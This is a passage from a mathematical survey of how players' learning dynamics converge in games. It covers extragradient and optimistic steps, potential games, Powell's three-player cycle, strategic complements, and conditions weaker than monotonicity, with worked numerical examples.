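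Both papers assume strong monotonicity, but *A Symmetric Gauss-Seidel Based Alternating Proximal ALM for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Sun, Wang and Zhao, 2026) needs only a monotone and Lipschitz $F$, even when players share linear constraints. In each round, the players update one at a time, in one order and then in reverse, and each update minimises a simple quadratic function. This avoids solving a linked game in every round. The sweep comes from convex optimisation, where one sweep exactly solves the joint quadratic problem with a particular proximal penalty added.

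### Extragradient and optimistic steps

Players can also approximate the joint step by guessing the slopes at the new profile. The joint step satisfies $x^+ = x - \tau F(x^+)$ when choices are unlimited. Korpelevich's extragradient method, from 1976, estimates $F(x^+)$ with a trial step:

$$\hat x = x - \tau F(x), \qquad x^+ = x - \tau F(\hat x) .$$

In an extragradient step, the players calculate a trial profile, measure their slopes there, and then move from the original profile using those slopes. If a player's cost is linear in its own choice, its slope depends only on the others' choices, and the step is the same as stopping the inner loop after two responses.

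The method converges in every monotone game that has an equilibrium if $\tau < 1/L$. Without limits on choices, the proof takes a few lines. Expanding the square gives

$$\|x^+ - x^*\|^2 = \|x-x^*\|^2 - 2\tau F(\hat x)\cdot(x - x^*) + \tau^2\|F(\hat x)\|^2 .$$

Monotonicity gives $F(\hat x)\cdot(\hat x - x^*) \ge 0$, and $x - \hat x = \tau F(x)$, so $F(\hat x)\cdot(x-x^*)$ is at least $\tau F(\hat x)\cdot F(x)$. Substituting this and completing the square leaves

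$$\|x^+-x^*\|^2 \le \|x-x^*\|^2 - \tau^2\|F(x)\|^2 + \tau^2\|F(\hat x) - F(x)\|^2 .$$

Since $\hat x$ is at distance $\tau\|F(x)\|$ from $x$, the last term is at most $\tau^4L^2\|F(x)\|^2$. The squared distance therefore falls by at least $\tau^2(1-\tau^2L^2)\|F(x)\|^2$ per round.

In the pursuit game without own costs, $L = 1$ and $\|F(x)\|$ is the distance from equilibrium, so the bound implies that each round multiplies the squared distance by at most $1 - \tau^2 + \tau^4$. The factor is exactly this, because one round takes $(x, y)$ to $\big((1-\tau^2)x - \tau y,\; (1-\tau^2)y + \tau x\big)$, and $(1-\tau^2)^2 + \tau^2 = 1 - \tau^2 + \tau^4$. With $\tau = 1/2$, play from (1, 0) goes to (0.75, 0.5) and then to about (0.31, 0.75). Convergence is fastest at $\tau = 1/\sqrt2$, where each round multiplies the distance by about 0.87.

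When the players' choices are constrained, they project both steps onto their allowed sets, and the method still converges. Extragradient play therefore converges to the equilibrium in the version of this game that is equivalent to matching pennies, while simultaneous proximal play stays at least 1 away from it.

Briceño-Arias and Combettes, in *Monotone operator methods for Nash equilibria in non-potential games*, use a related method for games in which each player's cost has an individual part and a part shared by all players. The individual parts must together be monotone and Lipschitz. The shared part must be convex, but it can have kinks, and it can represent a joint constraint by being infinite at forbidden profiles. In each round the players take one gradient step for the individual parts, one joint proximal step for the shared part, and a second gradient step that corrects the first.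 Without a shared part, this is the extragradient step. Calculation errors don't prevent convergence if their total size is finite.

They also give a method with one gradient step per round, but it requires $F$, which covers only the individual parts, to be cocoercive, meaning that $(F(x)-F(y))\cdot(x-y)$ is at least a fixed positive multiple of $\|F(x)-F(y)\|^2$. This condition fails in the pursuit game without own costs, where the dot product is always zero.

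Popov's method of 1980, now usually known in a closely related form as the optimistic gradient method, saves the extra slope calculation by using the last round's slopes. The players assume that the slopes will change by as much as they did last time, so they estimate $F(x^+)$ as $2F(x_t) - F(x_{t-1})$ and move to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tau\big(2F(x_t) - F(x_{t-1})\big) .$$

Unlike ordinary gradient steps, this method includes a forecast of the other players' next move. For small enough $\tau$, it also converges in monotone games that have an equilibrium. The table compares the methods in the pursuit game without own costs.

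| Method | Slope calculations per player per round | Long-run factor at τ = 1/2 | Converges for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, simultaneous | 1 | 1.118 | no τ |
| Separate steps, taking turns | 1 | 1 | no τ |
| Taking turns with extrapolation | 1 | 0.866 | τ < 1 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.901 | τ < 1 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 0.707 | τ < 0.577 |
| Joint step | solves a game | 0.894 | every τ |

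The four methods that converge do so geometrically here because play rotates at a single speed. In larger games, some directions can rotate much more slowly than others, and a step size small enough for the fastest direction makes little progress in the slowest.

### How fast the last profile converges

For monotone games in general, researchers distinguish how fast the average profile converges from how fast the last one does. Nemirovski showed in 2004 that if the players average the trial profiles of an extragradient method, the error, which measures how much they could still gain by changing their strategies, shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ over $k$ rounds. No method that uses only gradients can improve on this rate in general.

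The last profile can converge more slowly than the average profile. Golowich and colleagues proved in 2020 that for extragradient its error can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt k$, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds instead of twice as many. The proof above shows that the values of $\|F\|^2$ have a finite sum, so some round among the first $k$ has slopes of size at most a constant times $1/\sqrt k$, but it doesn't show that the last round does. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel proved this in 2022 by showing that $\|F\|$ never rises from one round to the next if $\tau$ is small enough. The same year, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng proved the same rate for games with limits on choices, for both the extragradient and the optimistic method.

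Yoon and Ryu showed in 2021 that a small change to the extragradient method makes the last profile converge as fast as the average. In round $k$, both halves of the step also pull play towards the starting profile, by a fraction $1/(k+2)$ of the distance. This pull acts like an own cost that fades away, so it stops play from circling but eventually becomes too weak to keep it from the equilibrium. The size of the slopes then shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and they proved that no method of this kind can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. In 2023 Cai and Zheng obtained the same rate with a version of the optimistic method in which each player needs only its own slope, once per round.

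In strongly monotone games, the optimistic and extragradient methods converge geometrically. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* proves that in two-player zero-sum games they need a number of rounds proportional to $L/\mu$, while plain gradient steps can need a number proportional to $(L/\mu)^2$. In the pursuit game with $\mu = 0.01$, a favourable case for extragradient, that method halves the error in seven rounds with $\tau = 1/2$, while plain steps need about 13,900.

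Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng showed in 2025 that in some finite games the last profile can converge without a method designed for that purpose. In these games, each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games. Each player runs a learning rule whose averages converge, but plays the average of all the rule's choices so far instead of its current choice. The last profile played is then that average, so it converges too.

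The rule requires each action's payoff against the opponents' current choices, but the player now sees only payoffs against the opponents' averages. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover the missing payoffs. If $g_t$ lists the payoffs of the player's actions against the opponents' averages in round $t$, then $t\,g_t - (t-1)\,g_{t-1}$ lists the same actions' payoffs against the opponents' current choices. When the players' payoffs always sum to zero, using these recovered payoffs in an optimistic version of multiplicative weights gives an error in the last profile that shrinks like $(\log d)/k$, where $d$ is the number of actions per player. The method requires linear payoffs, so it doesn't extend to the quantity game, where a player's own cost is curved.

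## Which games converge because the players' incentives are aligned?

The methods that converge in every monotone game require players to take trial steps, extrapolate, or solve a penalised game together. Plain best responses are enough in some games where players strongly influence each other, because their incentives are aligned. These include potential games, where a player who lowers its own cost also lowers a function that all players share, and games with strategic complements, where each player wants to raise its choice when the others raise theirs.

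### One function for every player

Monderer and Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. A game has a potential $P$ if, whenever player $i$ alone changes its choice from $x_i$ to $z$, $P$ changes by exactly as much as that player's cost:

$$P(z, x_{-i}) - P(x_i, x_{-i}) = f_i(z, x_{-i}) - f_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

The players' costs can differ. In the quantity game, the function

$$P(x) = \tfrac12\sum_i x_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j - \sum_i x_i$$

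is a potential, because its derivative in $x_i$ is the slope of firm $i$'s own cost. The potential isn't the firms' total cost. With four firms it is lowest at the equilibrium, where each firm produces 0.4 at a cost of −0.08, but if each produced 0.25, each would have a cost of −0.125.

In a potential game the game gradient $F$ is the gradient of $P$. Second derivatives of a single function don't depend on the order of differentiation, so a smooth game can have a potential only if

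$$\frac{\partial^2 f_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial^2 f_j}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_i} \quad\text{for every pair of players.}$$

If each player's choices form an interval, this condition is also sufficient. Both sides are 1/2 in the quantity game, but they are 1 and −1 in the pursuit game, so the pursuit game has no potential. It also has no weighted potential, which would change in proportion to each player's cost, because positive weights can't make influences of opposite sign equal. For linear-quadratic games on networks, the condition requires a kind of symmetry in the links, and Parise and Ozdaglar turned to monotonicity partly to cover networks that lack it.

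A finite game has an exact potential only if the movers' gains sum to zero whenever two players, each switching between two actions, alternate moves around the four resulting profiles. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, each of the four moves in one direction gains the mover 2, so the gains sum to 8 and the game has no exact potential. The doctrines game has none either, although both groups in it do best by agreeing.

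When players in a finite potential game move one at a time, and only if they gain, each move lowers $P$, so no profile can occur twice. Play must therefore stop at a profile where nobody can gain by moving, which is a pure equilibrium. This also proves that every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium. In the four-firm market, the first round of turns lowers $P$ from 0 to −0.5, −0.625, −0.656 and −0.664, toward its minimum of −0.8.

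The argument fails if players move simultaneously. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can keep left or right. Each has a cost of 1 if they choose different sides and 0 if they choose the same side, so their common cost is a potential. If they start on different sides, either driver could remove the cost by switching alone, but both switch and are mismatched again. This repeats forever, so the potential stays at 1. In the four-firm market's simultaneous cycle, each of the four moves would lower $P$ by 0.5 if made alone, but together they raise it from 0 to 1.

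### Continuous time and mixed equilibria

In continuous time the drivers change their strategies gradually, so the potential keeps falling, but play can still get stuck at a mixed equilibrium. Let $x$ and $y$ be each driver's probability of keeping left minus its probability of keeping right. The expected cost is $(1-xy)/2$, so each driver moves towards 1 if the other's value is positive and towards −1 if it is negative. If $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, the drivers coordinate on one side. If the signs differ, play moves in a straight line towards the opposite mismatched corner, but usually one value changes sign first and the drivers then coordinate.

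The exception is when $y = -x$, where the line runs through (0, 0), the equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. From the corner (1, −1), play reaches this point in time $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Both drivers are then indifferent, and the equation allows them to stay for any length of time before leaving, so the solution is not unique and the time to reach a pure equilibrium has no upper bound.

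Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, proved that such starting points are exceptional. In almost every finite potential game, continuous-time best-response dynamics converge to a pure equilibrium from almost every start. Here "almost every" means all except a set of zero volume. They also proved that play approaches the set of equilibria exponentially fast from almost every start in any finite potential game. Harris had shown exponential convergence for zero-sum games and conjectured it for potential games.

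The proof shows that, near a mixed equilibrium, the potential differs from its equilibrium value by an amount that shrinks like the square of the distance, while its rate of change shrinks only in proportion to the distance. On the drivers' line, at distance $x$ along each axis, the excess is $x^2/2$ and it falls at a rate of about $x$. Play that converges to the mixed equilibrium must therefore arrive in finite time. But the dynamics can't squeeze a region with positive volume into a set of zero volume in finite time, so the set of starting points that lead there has zero volume.

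Once play is close to a pure equilibrium where any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff, the best responses stop changing. Each player then moves straight towards their equilibrium strategy, and the distance to it shrinks like $e^{-t}$.

### Games that are almost potential games

Few real games have an exact potential. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, measure how far a finite game is from having one. They compare it with a potential game by calculating, for every change of action by a single player, the difference between that player's gains in the two games. The largest difference, $\delta$, is the distance between the games. The nearest potential game can be found by convex optimisation.

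When each player's gain from a move differs by at most $\delta$ from the gain in a nearby potential game, and players move one at a time and only when they gain, play ends up among profiles where no player can gain more than $\delta h$. Here $h$ is the number of profiles in the game. If play follows a cycle of $k$ moves, the movers' gains sum to zero in the potential game, so they sum to at most $k\delta$ in the actual game. Every move gains something, so no single move gains more than $k\delta$, and $k$ is at most $h$.

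The bound can be too loose to be useful. In one of the paper's examples, a two-by-two game at distance 2 from a potential game, it allows gains of up to 8. No player can gain more than 8 at any profile of that game, so the bound rules out nothing, even though play converges to the unique equilibrium. The factor $h$ also grows exponentially with the number of players.

When a game is far from every potential game, a tiny change in payoffs can determine whether play converges. Candogan and colleagues give a two-by-two game with one payoff of $\theta$, where play reaches a pure equilibrium. If that payoff becomes $-\theta$, play cycles forever, and at one profile on the cycle a player can gain 2 by switching strategies, however small $\theta$ is. The gains around the cycle sum to about 4, so the game is at a distance of about 1 from the nearest potential game.

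Under fictitious play in a potential game, the frequencies of players' past actions converge to equilibrium. If a game is only close to a potential game, but close enough, and has finitely many equilibria, the frequencies still converge to a small neighbourhood of the equilibria.

### Powell's three players

When choices are continuous, a falling potential doesn't guarantee convergence even if players take turns, because the decreases can become smaller and smaller while the moves stay long. M. J. D. Powell gave an example in 1973 as a warning about minimising a function one variable at a time. Facchinei, Piccialli and Sciandrone (2011), in *Decomposition algorithms for generalized potential games*, read it as a game. Three players choose $u$, $v$ and $z$ between −10 and 10, and all pay the same cost:

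$$P = -uv - vz - uz + \sum_{t\in\{u,v,z\}}\Big[(t-1)_+^2 + (-t-1)_+^2\Big],$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The squared terms are zero while a choice is between −1 and 1. Let $s$ be the sum of the other two players' choices. Ignoring the limits of ±10, a player's best response is $1 + s/2$ if $s$ is positive and $-1 + s/2$ if $s$ is negative. If $s$ is zero, every choice between −1 and 1 is equally good.

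The table shows the players' positions as they take turns, starting from $(-1.8, 1.4, -1.2)$. The last column gives the player who could lower the cost by moving from the nearest corner of the cube $[-1, 1]^3$.

| Mover | Profile after the move | Shared cost | Nearest corner | Who could gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.1, 1.4, −1.2) | 1.670 | (1, 1, −1) | 3 |
| 2 | (1.1, −1.05, −1.2) | 1.268 | (1, −1, −1) | 1 |
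| 3 | (1.1, −1.05, 1.025) | 1.117 | (1, −1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (−1.013, −1.05, 1.025) | 1.054 | (−1, −1, 1) | 3 |
| 2 | (−1.013, 1.006, 1.025) | 1.026 | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (−1.013, 1.006, −1.003) | 1.013 | (−1, 1, −1) | 2 |

Play keeps cycling around these six corners, getting closer to them each time. The cost falls at every move but never goes below 1. None of the corners is an equilibrium. At (1, 1, −1), for example, the third player could lower the cost from 1 to −4 by moving to 2. But the second player moves first, and because the other two players' choices nearly cancel, it jumps to about −1 for almost no gain. By the third player's turn, the first two players' choices nearly cancel as well, so the large gain is no longer available. The same happens at every corner, because the player who could gain a lot always moves second.

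A small error in the starting point breaks the cycle. The imbalance that each mover responds to eventually has the wrong sign, so a player stays where it is, and all three choices then move together to 10 or −10. The cycle still exists even though each player's cost is convex in its own choice and the choices are bounded, so those conditions can't guarantee convergence in a potential game.

### Why two players can't be trapped this way

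*On the convergence of the block nonlinear Gauss–Seidel method under convex constraints* (Grippo and Sciandrone, 2000) explains why Powell's counterexample needed three variables. Suppose players take turns minimising a smooth common function, and play keeps returning close to some profile just after player $i$ has moved. Player $i$ has nothing to gain at that profile. The next player has nothing to gain to first order, because otherwise its best response would lower the function by at least some fixed amount each time play came close. The function would then fall without limit, which is impossible if play keeps returning to the same neighbourhood. With only two players, this means neither can gain to first order.

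With two players, this argument covers both, so at any profile that play keeps approaching, neither player can lower its own cost to first order by a small change. If costs are also convex in each player's own choice, any such profile is an equilibrium. With three players, the argument leaves one out, and in Powell's game that player could gain by changing its choice.

Grippo and Sciandrone also show that with $N$ players it is enough for the function to be strictly quasiconvex in the choices of each of the first $N-2$. Between any two of a player's choices, the cost is then strictly below the larger of the costs at those two choices, so it has no flat stretches. This prevents the player from repeatedly making long moves for gains that shrink to zero. In a three-player game, only one player needs such a cost. The four-firm market converges under turn-taking because every firm's cost has this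 property.

### What the penalty adds

Staying put costs a player no penalty, so a proximal response must lower the player's cost, and with it the potential, by at least the penalty:

$$P(\text{after}) \le P(\text{before}) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\|\text{move}\|^2 .$$

If play keeps returning near some profile, the potential can't decrease without bound. The sum of the squared lengths of all the moves is therefore finite, so the moves shrink to zero. This is Attouch's argument for a single agent, and it works here because one fixed function measures every player's gains.

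As the moves shrink, all the profiles within a round approach the same limit. Each player makes a proximal response at one of these profiles, and the slope of the penalty goes to zero, so no player has a first-order gain at the limit. Each move in Powell's cycle has length about 2, so under the proximal penalty it would have to lower the potential by at least $2/\tau$.

From $(-1.1, 1.05, -1.025)$, plain best responses follow Powell's cycle, and the first player jumps to about 1.01. With $\tau = 1$, the first player moves only to −1.025. The other two players' choices are then both negative, so the second player moves to −1. The third moves to about −1.68, and all three then decrease to the equilibrium $(-10, -10, -10)$. Any positive $\tau$ prevents the cycle, whereas in the four-firm market under simultaneous play, the safe $\tau$ depends on the number of firms. Grippo and Sciandrone show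 that the last two players in the order don't need a penalty, so in Powell's game only the first player needs one.

If a player's cost isn't convex in its own choice, play with a penalty on moving can settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium, even in a potential game. Facchinei and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty towards zero, but only when the players' moves have become short compared with its current weight. They prove that if play approaches some profile over the rounds in which the penalty is reduced, that profile is an equilibrium. Their method requires each player to find the global minimum of a nonconvex cost at every turn.

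### Players who share a constraint

Facchinei and colleagues wanted to cover games in which one player's choice limits what the others may do. For example, when internet users send data along fixed paths, the total traffic on each link can't exceed its capacity. Each user benefits from its own data rate and pays a price for each link on its path, which depends on the total traffic on that link. The game has a potential, equal to total link prices minus total user benefits. A central computer could minimise it, but the users would have to coordinate closely and exchange a lot of information.

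Turn-taking avoids this. Each mover picks from the choices that are feasible given the others' current choices, so every move satisfies the shared constraint. With a fixed penalty and costs that are convex in each player's own choice, Facchinei and colleagues prove that every limit point of play is an equilibrium if each player's feasible set varies continuously with the others' choices. For two players, they need neither the penalty nor the convexity.

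Shared constraints usually create many equilibria. For example, if two users with costs $-x$ and $-y$ share a capacity of 1, every division that uses the full capacity is an equilibrium. If the users start from zero and take turns making plain best responses, the first takes everything. If they take turns making proximal responses with $\tau = 1/4$, each adds 0.25 per turn, and they end with 0.5 each. If they made plain best responses simultaneously, both would take 1 and exceed the capacity.

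### Stopping at a poor equilibrium

Turn-taking can also stop at an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, give an example in which two players both receive

$$5 - |x_1 + x_2| - 0.1\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

The players do best at (0, 0), where each gets 5. At (4, −4) each gets only 1.8, but neither can gain by moving alone. If the first player moves from 4 towards 0, it gains at most 0.8 per unit from the last term and loses 1 per unit from the first. If the first player starts at 4, the second player's best response is −4, and play stops there. Every profile $(a, -a)$ with $a$ between −5 and 5 is an equilibrium.

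A proximal penalty does not help, because it leaves every equilibrium in place. The difficulty is the kink in $|x_1+x_2|$, where the players could gain only by moving together along it. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that if the common term is smooth and includes a strictly concave term, turn-taking converges to the unique best equilibrium. For a smooth concave function, a point that no player can improve on alone is a maximum.

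Smoothing the kink makes play converge to the right limit, but this can take many turns. If a parabola replaces the kink wherever $x_1 + x_2$ is within 0.1 of zero, each turn from $(4, -4)$ shrinks the mover's choice to about 98% of the size of the other's, so halving the choices takes about 35 turns. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues instead have a coordinator maximise a simpler function that never exceeds the potential and equals it at the current profile. The players move to that maximum, and the coordinator builds a new function there. This converges exponentially fast to the best equilibrium, even with kinks, but the players no longer act on their own.

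In finite games, occasional mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose one player updates at a time and usually best-responds, but sometimes picks another action, with a probability that shrinks as the loss from that action grows. In a potential game, as mistakes become rare, play spends most of its time at the profiles with the best potential. Candogan and colleagues show that in near-potential games, play mostly stays at profiles whose potential is within $4\delta(h-1)$ of the best.

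### Strategic complements

For strategic complements, we need only the signs of the players' influences. In a smooth game where each player chooses a number from a bounded interval, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial^2 f_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} \le 0 \quad\text{for every pair of players,}$$

so when others raise their choices, raising one's own becomes cheaper. If a choice has several components, raising one must also make raising the others cheaper. Topkis analysed these games, called supermodular games, in 1979. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, list applications that include price competition, arms races, bank runs and the adoption of new technology. Costs don't need to be convex.

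The condition makes best responses increasing, meaning that a player's smallest and largest best responses don't fall when its rivals raise their choices. Suppose all players start at their lowest choices and, in each round, simultaneously make their smallest best responses. No one can move down in the first round, so the responses in the second round are at least as high as those in the first, and the same argument applies to every later round. The choices never fall and can't exceed their upper limits, so they converge. If costs are continuous, the limit is an equilibrium.

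Play from the lowest profile rises to the lowest equilibrium. It starts below any equilibrium $x^*$, and because best responses are increasing, it can never pass $x^*$. Similarly, play from the highest profile falls to the highest equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, state more generally that play rises to an equilibrium from any profile where everyone's largest best response is at least their current choice, and falls to one from any profile where everyone's smallest best response is at most their current choice.

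From other starting points, play stays between the path that starts at the bottom and the path that starts at the top. It therefore approaches the region between the lowest and highest equilibria, but it may never settle there. Suppose two players choose efforts between 0 and 1, and each minimizes the cost $x^2/2 - g(y)x$, where $x$ is the player's own effort, $y$ is the other's, and $g(y) = 3y^2 - 2y^3$. Each player's best response is then $g(y)$, and the equilibria are (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1). If the players respond simultaneously from (0.6, 0.6), both efforts go to 0.648, then 0.716, and rise toward 1. From (0.4, 0.4), both fall toward 0. From (0.6, 0.4), play goes to (0.352, 0.648), then (0.716, 0.284), and approaches a cycle that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

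Two players who take turns always converge, because each player's choices then move in only one direction. Starting from (0.6, 0.4), both efforts fall to 0 if the player at 0.6 moves first and rise to 1 if the player at 0.4 does. Each player's cost is 0 at the lower equilibrium and −0.5 at the higher one. When players benefit from one another's higher choices, as here, Milgrom and Roberts show that the highest equilibrium is the best for everyone and the lowest is the worst.

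With three players, best responses can cycle even when the players take turns. Suppose player 1 wants to match player 3, player 2 wants to match player 1, and player 3 wants to match player 2, and they move in the order 3, 2, 1. From (0, 1, 0), one round takes them to (1, 0, 1), and the next takes them back. Symmetry can rule out such cycles. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* credits Kandori and Rob with a 1995 proof that every best-response path reaches an equilibrium in finite, symmetric games with strict complementarity.

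If a game with strategic complements has only one equilibrium, the best-response paths from the lowest and highest profiles both converge to it, and so do simultaneous best responses from every other start. Price competition between firms with linear demand is an example. Milgrom and Roberts prove convergence for a much wider class of adaptive rules, including fictitious play. Once all players stay above some profile, a player's smallest best response to that profile gives a higher payoff than any choice below it, whatever the others do from then on. A player who learns from experience eventually drops those lower choices, which raises the lower bound, and the same reasoning lowers the upper bound. The proof uses only comparisons between payoffs, so it also covers some games that have strategic complements only after each payoff is replaced by its logarithm.

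Strong influence between players doesn't prevent convergence to some equilibrium. In the earlier example, each of four firms expanded by half of its rivals' total expansion, and no amount of caution could stabilise the market. If output has an upper limit, simultaneous best responses that start just above the resting point rise to that limit, where all four firms are in equilibrium.

The analyst can choose how to order each player's choices. In a two-firm Cournot market, each firm produces less when the other produces more, but if we measure the second firm's output downwards, the game has strategic complements. In the market with tripled reactions, the lowest and highest profiles are then the ones where one firm produces as much as possible and the other nothing, and play from them reaches the two lopsided equilibria. Play that starts with both firms producing nothing cycles, but this doesn't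 contradict the theorem because that profile is neither the lowest nor the highest. Reversing an order doesn't work with three firms, because at least two of them must be measured in the same direction. It also fails in the pursuit game, where reversing one player's order changes the sign of both influences, so they remain opposed.

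## How far can monotonicity be relaxed?

Some games are neither monotone nor potential games, yet are easy for the players. Suppose two sellers charge prices $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 5. The first sells $e^{-p+q/2}$ units, the second sells $e^{-q+p/2}$, and production is free. With negative revenue as the cost, the game gradient is

$$F(p,q) = \big((p-1)\,e^{-p+q/2},\; (q-1)\,e^{-q+p/2}\big).$$

Each seller's best price is 1 whatever the other charges, so best responses reach the equilibrium in one round. But the game isn't monotone, because the slope of a seller's cost falls as its price rises above 2.

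Monotonicity also fails for generative adversarial networks, whose losses are not convex in either network's weights. Arefizadeh and Nedić (2026), in *Existence of Solutions for Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games*, cite researchers on radio networks and electricity markets who call such assumptions unrealistic. Even when a game is monotone, this can be hard to prove because the inequality must hold for every pair of strategy profiles.

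The table lists the main weaker conditions. Here $x^*$ is one fixed profile, $\rho \ge 0$ and $c > 0$ are constants, and $x$ and $y$ range over all allowed profiles.

| Condition | Requirement | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudomonotone | if $F(y)\cdot(x-y) \ge 0$, then $F(x)\cdot(x-y) \ge 0$ | the size of the slopes, keeping only signs |
| Minty | $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*) \ge 0$ | comparisons between profiles other than $x^*$ |
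| Variational stability | Minty, with equality only at equilibria | the same comparisons, but it excludes pure rotation |
| Cohypomonotone | $(F(x)-F(y))\cdot(x-y) \ge -\rho\,\lVert F(x)-F(y)\rVert^2$ | the sign, within a limit |
| Weak Minty | $F(x)\cdot(x-x^*) \ge -\rho\,\lVert F(x)\rVert^2$ | both the sign and the other comparisons |
| Uniform P-function | $\max_i\,(F_i(x)-F_i(y))\cdot(x_i-y_i) \ge c\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2$ | the sum over players |

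### Conditions centred on one equilibrium

A game can be pseudomonotone without being monotone if one player's choice rescales everyone's slopes. Take the costs $(1+y^2)x^2/2$ for the first player and $y^2/2 + y^4/4$ for the second. Then $F(x,y) = (1+y^2)\,(x,y)$, which is the monotone map $(x,y)$ multiplied by a positive factor. That factor doesn't change any sign in the pseudomonotone condition, so the game is pseudomonotone. But between $(10, 0)$ and $(9, 1)$, $F$ changes by $(8, 2)$ while the profile changes by $(-1, 1)$. The inner product of these changes is $-6$, so the game isn't monotone. Rosen's weights are constant, so they can't cancel the factor $1+y^2$, which depends on the profile.

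The pricing game satisfies the Minty condition without being pseudomonotone. With $x^* = (1,1)$, the Minty product is the sum of the sellers' squared distances from a price of 1, each multiplied by that seller's sales, so it's never negative. At $(2,2)$ the two components of $F$ are equal, so the product of $F$ with the move to $(2.5, 1.5)$ is zero. Pseudomonotonicity would then require the product of $F$ at $(2.5, 1.5)$ with the same move to be nonnegative, but that product is about −0.06.

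The extragradient proof uses monotonicity only once, to show that $F(\hat x)\cdot(\hat x - x^*) \ge 0$ at the trial profile $\hat x$. The Minty condition requires exactly this inequality. So if the game satisfies the Minty condition and the step is below $1/L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $F$, all limit points of the extragradient method are stationary from any start, meaning that they satisfy the first-order equilibrium condition. In a pseudomonotone game, every stationary profile satisfies the Minty inequality, so play converges to a stationary profile.

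The Minty condition also guarantees that $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium, even if the players' costs aren't convex. If only player $i$ deviates from $x^*$, the inequality becomes $F_i(x)\cdot(x_i - x_i^*) \ge 0$, so player $i$'s cost never falls as $x_i$ moves away from $x_i^*$ in a straight line.

Plain gradient steps need variational stability, which Mertikopoulos and Zhou introduced in 2019. For a step of length $\nu$,

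$$\|x^+ - x^*\|^2 \le \|x-x^*\|^2 - 2\nu\,F(x)\cdot(x-x^*) + \nu^2\|F(x)\|^2 .$$

Away from equilibrium the middle term is strictly negative, and when $\nu$ is small it outweighs the last term. In the game with costs $xy$ and $-xy$, the Minty condition holds but the middle term is always zero, so simultaneous steps spiral outward. The pricing game is variationally stable, as is any game that satisfies Rosen's condition. Mertikopoulos and Zhou proved that if the choice sets are bounded and the steps shrink suitably, play converges to the set of equilibria from any starting point, even when players measure their slopes with random errors.

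Their local version requires the inequality only near an equilibrium. In the earlier effort game, which has equilibria at $(0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,1)$, only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are locally stable in this sense. With small enough steps, play that starts near either of these two converges to it with high probability.

### Steps that must be long enough

In the earlier ring, each player's best response is $-r$ times the choice of the player before it. When $r = 3$ and player $i$'s cost is $x_i^2/2 + 3x_{i-1}x_i$, the only equilibrium is $(0,0,0)$. At $(1,-1,0)$ the slopes are $F = (1, 2, -3)$, so $F(x)\cdot x = -1$ and the Minty condition fails.

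The failure is limited, however. For any profile whose choices sum to zero, $F(x)\cdot x = -\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ and $\|F(x)\|^2 = 7\|x\|^2$. If all choices are equal, $F(x)\cdot x$ is positive. Together, these two cases imply the weak Minty condition with $\rho = 1/14$. Because $F$ is linear, the game is also cohypomonotone with the same $\rho$.

Small steps can't reach this equilibrium. In continuous time, the path $\dot x = -F(x)$ spirals outward, and any method with very short steps follows that path. The joint proximal step, in which all players move to the equilibrium of the penalised game, converges only if $\tau$ is large enough. It satisfies $x = x^+ + \tau F(x^+)$, so

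$$\|x - x^*\|^2 = \|x^+-x^*\|^2 + 2\tau F(x^+)\cdot(x^+-x^*) + \tau^2\|F(x^+)\|^2 .$$

Under the weak Minty condition, the last two terms add up to at least $\tau(\tau - 2\rho)\|F(x^+)\|^2$. If $\tau > 2\rho$, the new profile is closer to $x^*$ than the old one. A smaller $\tau$ gives no such guarantee, because the middle term can be negative, and as $\tau$ decreases it shrinks linearly while the last term shrinks quadratically.

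In the ring, the threshold is exact, at $\tau = 1/7$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium eventually grows by 1.5% per step, whereas with $\tau = 0.5$ it shrinks by at least a third per step. In monotone games $\rho$ is zero, so the dynamics converge for every positive $\tau$.

Ordinary extragradient diverges in the ring for every step length. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan found a remedy in 2021, which is to take a long trial step and then a shorter actual one:

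$$\hat x = x - \gamma F(x), \qquad x^+ = x - aF(\hat x).$$

If $\gamma \le 1/L$, the Lipschitz condition gives $F(\hat x)\cdot F(x) \ge \tfrac12\|F(\hat x)\|^2$. Expanding the square as in the extragradient proof then yields

$$\|x^+-x^*\|^2 \le \|x-x^*\|^2 - a\,(\gamma - 2\rho - a)\,\|F(\hat x)\|^2 .$$

The trial step $\gamma$ must therefore be longer than $2\rho$ but no longer than $1/L$, which is possible only if $\rho < 1/(2L)$. The actual step $a$ can take any positive value below $\gamma - 2\rho$. In the ring, $L = 4$, so $\gamma$ must lie between 1/7 and 1/4. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $a = 0.05$, the error falls by about 2.7% per round.

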